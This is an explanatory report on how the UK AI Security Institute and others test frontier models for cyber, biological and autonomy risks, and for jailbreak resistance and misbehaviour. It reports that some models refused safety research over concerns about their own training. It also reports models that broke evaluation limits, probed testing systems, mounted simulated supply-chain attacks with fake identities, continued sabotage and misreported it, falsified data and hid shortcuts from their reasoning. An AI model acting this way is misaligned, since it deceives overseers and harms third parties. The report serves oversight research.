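| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of a testing infrastructure fault unrelated to the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. That run made the headlines, but the medians are a better guide to what the model normally needs.

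Twelve successes out of twelve is much stronger evidence than three out of ten. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in twelve straight runs, so the true rate in this environment is probably higher than that. But since both Astra models solved every completed run, Zero Energy can no longer separate them by success rate, only by measures such as speed and cost. The newer model was nearly three times as fast and cost less than half as much. The Institute spent five months on the test, which lost much of its power to rank the best models the first time anyone used it. Henry de Zoete, the Institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

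According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), both Astra models got through the network by doing what the Institute called "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired tools as needed. The Institute had not seen this in its ranges before, and it surprised the testers. A model that can only reuse known techniques should do badly against a network without known weaknesses, so this behaviour probably explains the result better than speed or persistence.

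The Institute did its GPT-6.2 Astra runs between 10 and 13 November, when OpenAI had not yet released the model. OpenAI published the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, on 17 November. OpenAI was therefore still sharing models early a month after the White House reportedly dropped its objection. The median run took over 15 hours and the twelve runs add up to roughly 185 hours, so the testers must have done several at once to finish in four days. A single typical run of the slower GPT-6 Astra would have taken almost half of that four-day period.

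OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the top level of its own scale for cyber capability. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. The Institute said its results supported the rating, so readers do not have to rely only on OpenAI's assessment of its own model.

The Institute was open about the limits of the test:

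- It made a mistake in setting up the range, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they began as an attacker who already had a foothold.
- No security team was watching the network or responding to what the models did. There were automated controls, but nobody to notice an intruder and shut them out.
- The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. This gives an attacker fewer ways in, but also less to search through.
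- The models had no internet access.
- GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The setup mistake is the most serious of these, because the test measured how well the models moved around inside the network more than whether they could break in from outside. It affects the comparison with The Last Ones less, because the agent there also began with access to the network. The next version of Zero Energy will test the two starting points separately.

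The lack of defenders also limits the result. A competent security team would have 15 hours to notice a 15-hour attack, and an agent that works through a network by trial and error may well be easy to detect. Zero Energy cannot show whether the Astra models would have avoided detection or kept their access. In April the Institute said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which Zero Energy's automated controls partly provide.

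But the result offers little reassurance. The Institute described it as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what these models can do, and many organisations also have nobody watching their networks at night. Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The Institute plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy but has not yet published any results for them, so nobody can say from this range whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic or Google.

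### How far behind open models are

OpenAI can restrict who uses GPT-6.2 Astra and monitor what they do with it. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model after its release, because anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves), remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot take the model back. The time open models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore roughly the time defenders have before a dangerous skill becomes available to everyone.

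In the summer of 2026 the Institute measured how far two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in the Institute's internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025.

The Institute matched each open model to the closed model it most resembled and counted the months between their releases. On the 70 short tasks, each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On The Last Ones, most models had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

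| Open model | Short tasks | The Last Ones | Cost of a full range run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

The headline figure fits GLM-5.2 well but understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags. On the range, V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not at the frontier of cyber skills even when new, so its gap there must be longer than seven months. The Institute treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. But ranges are closer to a real attack, so they should matter more to someone planning a defence.

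GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The distinction matters for forecasting because better scaffolds might fix the second problem without a new model.

A full range run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, enough to pay for about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro at its developer's advertised price. Tasks that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 always solved cost 28 cents each with V4-Pro and $12.50 each with Opus 4.5. An attacker with thousands of poorly defended targets may therefore do better with a weaker model that is this much cheaper than with a stronger one.

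The testers did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller than they measured. But the closed models in the comparison were released by February 2026, before Mythos Preview's jump in April. With a gap of 4 to 7 months, open models would reach Mythos Preview's level between August and November, but the Institute warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

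### Biology and chemistry

For biological and chemical weapons, the Institute measures skills that legitimate scientists use and that someone making a weapon would also need. It does this because evaluators cannot test these weapons on a simulated network and would not want a model to produce a working recipe. The Institute keeps the details of the most dangerous tasks secret.

The simplest tests are two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. They cover experimental design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. The Institute gave the same questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. These low scores show how hard the questions are and leave plenty of room for models to score higher than experts.

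In 2022, the best models scored about 40% lower than biology experts. Models overtook the experts in 2024, and by 2025 they scored as much as 60% higher, earning about 61% of the available marks compared with the experts' 38%. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the models' performance against experts in chemistry was quickly catching up with their lead in biology.

The next tests go beyond answering questions and ask the model to write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Two AI models grade it from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential part is missing, so the procedure would not work. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. The Institute then had some of these protocols tried in a laboratory to check that the grades reflected what works in practice. These trials are expensive, but without them a protocol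 might score highly with the AI graders and still not work.

The most useful evidence comes from tests with people. The Institute asked non-experts to write protocols for viral recovery, some with help from frontier models and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate itself rose by a smaller factor than the odds. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have. The effect is still large, and it applies to people whose lack of training used to be a barrier.

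Models can also help when an experiment fails despite a good protocol. The AISI trends report found them up to 90% better than human experts at diagnosing what had gone wrong. They were weaker at designing plasmids, rings of DNA that scientists use in genetic engineering. The models could find the pieces in online databases but had trouble assembling them in the right order.

None of these tests shows whether a person with bad intentions could make a weapon. Making one would also take materials, equipment, practical skill and enough time to work undetected. The figures cover models only up to October 2025, and the companies have released several generations since. The plasmid result in particular may be out of date, because it required carrying out a long series of steps correctly, the kind of task on which models have improved most in cyber tests.

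The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

### Autonomy

The Institute also tests for skills that an AI system would need to act outside human control. One measure is how well models do ordinary software work alone. In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on tasks that would take a person an hour. By mid-2025, the best models succeeded over 40% of the time.

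Other tests measure dangerous capabilities more directly. The Institute breaks self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself onto other computers, into simplified tasks that it can run safely. The success rate on these tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The Institute also tests models on simplified AI research tasks, since a system that could do this research well might speed up the development of its successors.

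Each task covers only part of the process, under conditions that the testers control, and the model is following instructions, so a score of 60% does not mean that a model could escape in six attempts out of ten. The Institute found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves. The tests measure whether a model could do so if something led it to try. Finding out whether it would try requires different tests, which examine behaviour.

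The scaffold can change the results here too. In late 2024, outside developers' best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a public set of software engineering problems by almost 40% compared with a basic scaffold. The Institute tests a model when it is new, but people keep improving the software around it for months afterwards, so a score from before release may be too low by the time most customers are using the model.

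All of these measurements depend on the model doing its best. The Institute found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, which is known as sandbagging, but by late 2025 it had no evidence that they did so unprompted. Bengio and colleagues, whose report's secretariat includes Institute staff, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

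A pass is therefore more trustworthy than a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have solved Zero Energy twelve times without the necessary skills, even if the setup mistake made the job easier. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret, because it may have lacked the ability, the time or the right instructions. According to the same report, models also exploit loopholes in tests, which can produce a pass for the wrong reason, so testers have to read through what an agent did before trusting its score.

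## How the Institute tests safeguards and model behaviour

GPT-6 Astra's cyber safeguards were disabled when it broke through Zero Energy, but the released model should refuse if a member of the public asks it to attack a company. The Institute therefore separately tests how hard it is to get such help from the model with its safeguards on. A very capable model may be reasonably safe to release if its safeguards hold, and may do less damage than a weaker model that helps anyone who asks.

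More capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a standard set of difficult science questions with their resistance to attack in a public competition. Capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI judged that the amount of work the developer had put into the defences mattered far more.

A model can also cause harm when nobody is trying to misuse it. The Institute tests for this by giving the model a legitimate task and checking whether it goes beyond its instructions or works against them.

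### What a safeguard test measures

The testers act as attackers. With the safeguards switched on, they ask for help that the developer's rules prohibit and record whether they get it. In May 2026, a New York Times report republished by The Star described four of them testing a chatbot that refused at first but eventually gave them instructions for making anthrax.

A prohibited answer may pose little danger if it is wrong or too technical for a novice to use. But the Institute's broadest attacks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, so an attacker who gets past the defences loses little of the model's ability.

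The testers also look at how widely a weakness applies. Davies (2025), who heads the Institute's red team, said in *State of Jailbreaks* that the testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks. Making a weapon or running a cyber attack takes many exchanges with a model, so a trick that works once on one question is of limited use.

The clearest measure of progress is the time an expert needs to find a universal weakness. In tests of two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, this time rose from 10 minutes to over seven hours. The tester broke the older system with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new attack for the newer one. The UK government presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which makes it sound more general than it was because the comparison covers only two systems and one subject, biological misuse, which is among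 the best defended.

Safeguards were much weaker in other areas. Davies put the time needed to break them at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without any attack. An average across subjects would hide these differences, which matter because an attacker only needs to break the safeguards on the subject he cares about.

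Expert hours also measure the effort needed to find a weakness, not to use it. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, other people can copy it in minutes. Automation could also reduce the effort needed to find one. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* includes a February 2026 announcement of an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

By May 2026 the Institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Later results from other testers suggest that the best safeguards have since improved. In July the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how much an attacker would have to spend to break four leading models reliably. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, up to an estimated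 cost of about $14,000. FAR.AI did break Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, and it found that the strongest model would cost more than a hundred times as much to break as the weakest.

Both of the models whose safeguards held were released after the Institute's finding, so "every leading model" may no longer be true. But $14,000 is a small sum for a criminal gang or a hostile state, and FAR.AI's result doesn't show what they would find if they spent more.

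OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra improved further, refusing more of a fixed set of jailbreak attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The comparison favours Astra because those attacks were meant to defeat earlier models. Four private firms also attacked Astra before its release, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

Stricter safeguards also block more harmless requests. A good test should measure this too, because a developer could score perfectly on refusing harmful requests by making its model refuse everything. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%.

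### From finding to repair

When the testers find a weakness, they report it privately to the developer, which tries to fix it and tells them what it has done. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Davies told The New York Times. Security researchers report software flaws in a similar way, and the Institute has worked with the NCSC on how far those methods suit AI.

The Institute tested GPT-5.5 this way in spring 2026, using malicious cyber requests that OpenAI supplied and the model was supposed to refuse. According to Digital Watch, the testers found a weakness that made the model comply with every request, and OpenAI then responded to the finding. This is evidently the attack on OpenAI's "newest ChatGPT chatbot" that The New York Times said took about six hours. Because OpenAI chose the requests, the result shows how broad the weakness was only within the company's own definition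 of cyber misuse, not whether the same attack would have worked for biology.

Six hours is close to the seven it had taken to get past the best-defended system's safeguards against biological misuse. Cyber safeguards had been much weaker than biological ones, so this may be real progress, but one model is not enough to establish that.

After a developer fixes a jailbreak, testers need to attack the model again, because the fix may block the reported method but not a close variation of it. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI retried previously reported cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations of known attacks, and none produced a successful exploit on its benchmark. Its searches for new methods did find some that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against these and continued testing.

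That is good practice, but the company was checking its own fixes. It does not list the earlier attacks, so an outsider cannot tell whether the Institute's attack on GPT-5.5 was among them. The Institute also shares much of its own research only with certain agencies and companies. Publishing a working attack would help criminals, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how many reported weaknesses the developers have fixed.

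The loop works only while the developer controls the model, so it does not work for open-weight models. AISI therefore sees safeguards on the leading closed models mainly as a way to give defenders more time. That time is short, because open models are only 4 to 7 months behind on cyber skills.

### Whether a model stays within its instructions

Even in a test that requires hacking, the Institute sets limits on what the model may attack. In July 2026, the Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described how often models go outside those limits. The researchers define cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach a goal by a shortcut. They used an automated monitor to read the full record of each run, and checked it against examples people identified.

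Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines that were not the target or probed the testing software for the answer. In one case, the Institute had made a task impossible to solve by setting it up incorrectly. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the Institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but the Institute said it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

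More capable models did not cheat more often in these tests, which UK AISI takes as a sign that training matters more than raw ability. NIST, the US standards agency, cites a study in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models deliberately impossible versions of common tests, and more capable models generally cheated more. Both findings may be right, since a model can only score on an impossible task by taking a shortcut, and more capable models are better at finding one.

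Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Models did not consistently admit to their attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work, often did not mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. The Institute therefore has people review the records of all the capability tests it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its results.

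After agents attacked real open-source projects, including during the Institute's own tests that summer, its researchers simulated the same situation. They wanted to see whether GPT-6 Astra would try a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people use. They gave the agent a difficult cyber challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything it could reach, so it could not harm anyone.

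Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions did not say whether the internet was in bounds. It wrote malicious code for projects outside the exercise, created fake identities, and made legitimate contributions to win the developers' trust. When the testers ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4%. That rate still matters to a company that runs these agents many thousands of times, even if ordinary tasks are less likely to prompt the behaviour.

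These results are in tension with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Sol mounted a substantial attack on a planted, off-limits system in 55.4% of runs on very difficult tasks, and Astra never did. Yet the Institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's test covered two services planted close to the task, while the Institute's covered targets on a simulated internet. Astra may have learned to leave off-limits services close to the task alone without learning to avoid unsanctioned targets in general. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero in its test is limited evidence about other tasks.

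### Whether a model sabotages safety research

AI companies increasingly use models to help with safety research. A model that undermined this work could make its successors less safe, perhaps without anyone noticing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the Institute's test for this behaviour, in which a model acts as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company.

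By April 2026 the test had 297 scenarios, including some involving research that threatened the continued operation of the model being tested. The Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no unprompted sabotage by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, or by two older Claude models. The two newer models also almost never refused to help. In November 2025, the Institute had found that Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused safety tasks, in some cases because of concerns about being involved in their own training.

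The researchers then made the test harder by starting the model partway through a task, with a record that showed sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued and the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the Institute does not know the reason for the difference.

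This situation is artificial, but it could arise when one model takes over another's unfinished work. A model's behaviour in it is weaker evidence of whether the model would start sabotage by itself, and researchers do not yet know how the two are linked.

The Institute also found no sabotage by GPT-6 Astra. But Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified data in 36 of 100 runs of the same task. A result of "none found" depends heavily on how many runs the testers did and which tasks they chose. A test with 300 runs, for example, would miss behaviour as rare as Astra's about 60% of the time.

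### When a model recognises a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Suppose it recognises half of its test runs and never misbehaves in those. If testers see misbehaviour in 1% of all runs, the rate in the runs it did not recognise as tests is 2%, which is the better guide to actual use. If it recognises every test, testers can learn almost nothing from a clean result about how it behaves outside testing.

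All the models in the Institute's April study could reliably tell its test scenarios from records of real use when the researchers asked them to. The Institute therefore could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they recognised the test. But this result does not show that the models made the distinction unasked or acted on it.

Apollo measured how often models' reasoning expressed, without being asked, recognition that they were being tested. Astra's did so in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Because Astra recognised tests so often and testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

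Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that the supply-chain exercise might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had worked out that the targets were fake, the 12% figure would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

But a model can be wrong about whether it is in a simulation. Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had in fact connected it to the open internet. A model that will attack simulated people is therefore dangerous whenever it mistakes real people for simulated ones. The Institute is running more experiments to find out how much Astra's belief affects its actions.

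Evaluators try to make their tests harder for models to recognise, but small clues can reveal them. In November 2025 the Institute improved the software around its scenarios to make them more realistic, but models could still identify them as tests when asked. In April 2026 the Institute ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The Institute reported that the agent still named the Institute, inferred who its operator was, and worked out a timeline of some of the Institute's research.

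OpenAI bases its tests on real work rather than invented scenarios. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's use of AI, replayed each one up to a certain point, and had the new model, Astra, continue. An AI judge compared Astra's simulated continuation with the original record and mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the simulation was fairly convincing. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

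Testers can also set aside the runs in which a model mentions that it may be in a test. When OpenAI did this, Astra's advantage over Sol hardly changed, which suggests that the runs in which a model mentions a test do not explain the advantage. However, this check cannot detect a model that recognises a test without writing that down, and Astra needs to write down less than earlier models did. The Institute found that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. The Institute did not test whether Astra uses these abilities to evade monitoring.

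As an alternative, the Institute has tried probes, which are programs trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether it is underperforming on purpose. Probes worked well on small models, even on difficult tasks where monitors that read only the model's output did worse. Both methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a multi-step task with tools.

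## Joint testing with the US government and Google

The AI Security Institute and its counterpart in the US government both test frontier models before release, looking for many of the same dangers in many of the same models. The Institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models it tests. Both relationships give the Institute access and expertise, but they also make it depend on partners with interests of their own.

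### The American testing body

The American body, now on its third name, began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST in the Department of Commerce. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but indicated that the centre would not abandon safety. Britain had removed "safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier.

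At the end of September 2026, President Trump ordered federal departments to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). CAISI's new name is the title of NIST's list of the center's duties, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate.

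Like the Institute, CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers. It made its first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of the US government can take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

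The May agreements were a marked change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first, as noted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic's April announcement that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview had alarmed officials, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

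On 2 June Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to their models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order disclaims any intention to create a licensing system. Newsday reported that the government could vet models for up to a month before release. Trump had postponed an earlier signing ceremony because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead.

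In early August the White House went through the resulting framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a testing window of up to 30 days and a classified threshold, presumably for deciding which models the framework covers.

Thirty days would be generous by the Institute's standards, since its Zero Energy runs on an unreleased OpenAI model in November took four days. Both governments would have ample time if they tested in parallel. If the American testers go first and use the whole window, the Institute gets no testing time before release unless the developer starts the process earlier or delays the release.

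### What the two governments have tested together

The two institutes signed a partnership in April 2024, when both still had "safety" in their names. They agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. The AI Security Institute's publications list includes three joint evaluations since then. The first two, in November and December 2024, were pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The third, in July 2026, was a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which the testers found was behind the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

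That leaves more than a year and a half without a published joint evaluation, and the two bodies have published none of an American model since Trump returned to office. They have kept cooperating, and both took part in the attacks on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before the models launched in June 2026. But the public learned of that work from Anthropic. A company has less influence over a joint report by two governments than over a paragraph in its own launch announcement, so the public has lost a more independent account of the testing.

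Chinese models are also the easiest for the two governments to test together, because neither the developer nor the White House can keep an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 from the Institute. Both governments evaluated GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026 and published separate assessments.

The remits of the Institute and CAISSI overlap on cyber attacks and on biological and chemical weapons. NIST describes these as "demonstrable risks" and makes them the focus of CAISSI's evaluations. CAISSI also looks for backdoors and foreign influence in the models of America's adversaries. The Institute does more work on how models behave when nobody is misusing them, including whether they sabotage safety research or attack targets outside their instructions. CAISSI has published research on agents that cheat in evaluations, but loss of control is not on its list of duties. If the Institute loses early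 access to a model, these behavioural tests are therefore the ones the US government is least likely to replace.

CAISSI is an awkward partner for the Institute because it is also supposed to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". NIST also wants CAISSI's staff to help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. Narayan has promised to legislate where necessary and wants the Institute to help shape common standards in the G20. CAISSI's job therefore includes resisting some of what the British government might do with the test results that American officials share with the Institute.

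### The research agreement with Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has worked with the Institute since the Institute was founded in November 2023, at first mainly on testing. On 11 December 2025 the two signed a memorandum of understanding on research. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of the agreement, says it involves joint publications, shared research projects, technical discussions, and access to the company's proprietary models, data and ideas.

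The memorandum names three subjects:

- how to monitor a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought;
- "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows its instructions correctly but still behaves in ways that are bad for people's wellbeing;
- how AI might affect the economy, which the researchers will study by simulating real tasks, having experts score them, and sorting them by features such as complexity.

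Only the work on monitoring is directly relevant to whether a new model is safe to release. The other two subjects are worthwhile for a public research body, but Google would learn little from them about whether to launch Argon.

In an independent test, the Institute should decide what to look for, and a bad result gives the developer a reason to delay its product. In joint research of this kind, the Institute and Google agree on a question in advance, and Google usually has no launch that depends on the answer. Google may well show the Institute's researchers more of a model's internal workings in a research project than in a rushed test before release. But the researchers would be working as Google's collaborators, and a joint paper normally needs the agreement of all its authors.

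Model testing and monitoring research help each other. Testers who read a model's reasoning need to know when they can trust it, which is the subject of the monitoring research. Researchers from the Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already worked together on a paper about chain-of-thought monitoring, and no single company could have represented the whole industry.

Isaac and Larter present the agreement as part of a broader collaboration between Google and the British government on "safe and beneficial AI progress". The government therefore has reasons unrelated to testing to stay on good terms with Google. The memorandum does not stop the Institute from criticising a Gemini model, but an unflattering report would come from Google's partner in several other projects.

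### What is public about Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Argon in two stages. On 30 September 2026 Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". Google at first withheld it from the public over safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The first outside users were vetted cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program, who got the model without its usual guardrails, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Google said that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use Argon.

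Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that the Institute was testing Argon, so it had the model at least a day before the general public. He gave no start date, and the Institute may have received the model after the defenders in the Fairwind Program did. If so, whether it had access before release depends on which of Google's two launches counts as the release.

Because the launch was staged, the Institute had almost two weeks to test a finished model before most customers had it, and it did not have to ask Google to delay anything.

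Narayan also said that his scientists were "now conducting" their evaluations. If he meant this literally, Google released Argon to everyone the next day without waiting for the final results. Google may have had interim results, and testers often keep working with a model after launch. But there is no public evidence that the Institute's findings influenced Google's decision to release Argon.

Narayan did not say what the tests covered, beyond risks in general and safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section of about a page on independent outside testing in each of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber security; and harmful manipulation, which means using a model to influence people in damaging ways. The Institute works on all three, so it could have contributed to any of them. The report has no such section in its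 assessment of whether Argon has capabilities that could lead to loss of control, one of Narayan's main worries.

Google published its own safety account on the day of the general release. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, but that in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. In the longer report, Google does not find that its models significantly accelerate AI research overall, although they are automating parts of the work.

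Dragan and Popa also describe a mistake that matters to anyone who tests models from outside. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, which looked like an improvement, but it had partly learned to leave them out of its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

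An outside tester with only the finished model could easily have been misled, because the model's reasoning would have looked better than its behaviour was. Google found the problem because it knew how it had trained the model. Google deserves credit for publishing the mistake, but the episode shows how much testers depend on developers to tell them how a model was trained.

Neither government seems to have published a finding on Argon. In mid-November, a month after the minister's announcement, the Institute's list of publications had nothing on the model, and the news on CAISSI's page was about GLM-5.2. The Institute may have given its results to Google privately, as it usually does with weaknesses in safeguards. Its list, which goes back to February 2024, includes reports on individual models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none on a Gemini model. Some of its broader studies may well include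 Gemini, and the Institute told The New York Times that it had also found major safety gaps in Google's model. Narayan used Argon as his example of independent scrutiny, although the Institute has published less about Google's models than about those of any other leading developer.

Google has been vague about outside testing before. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and later said it had shared the model with the Institute only after that date. The campaign group PauseAI compiled a timeline of what followed. On 9 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had done its own tests before release, but did not answer direct questions about the Institute's involvement. The safety report, published a week later, did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not say who they were.

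The same complaint came up with Gemini 3 that November. A critic on the blog of the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked why Google would not name the outside testers so that they could confirm its basic claims on the day of release. Isaac and Larter named three of them in December: Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google published Argon's safety account on launch day, a clear improvement on the three-week wait for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

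### What each party sees

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises what AI developers should give independent evaluators under the EU's code of practice. This includes a model's chain of thought, its internal activity, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code has exceptions, such as for a model that the developer has shown to be as safe as an earlier one, and it gives the British government no rights. But it is a useful standard for judging what the Institute and CAISI get.

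| | Google | CAISSI | The Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Has it throughout development | Can test before release under its May 2026 agreement | Was testing Argon the day before general release |
| Safeguards | Builds them and can remove them | Often gets models with fewer or none | Has had models without cyber safeguards from OpenAI; not public for Argon |
| Internal reasoning | Full access, and knows how it trained the model | Not public | Has read it in tests of other models; not public for Argon |
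| Results | Its own, and what testers report to it | Its own, shared within the US government | Its own, shared with developers and allied governments |
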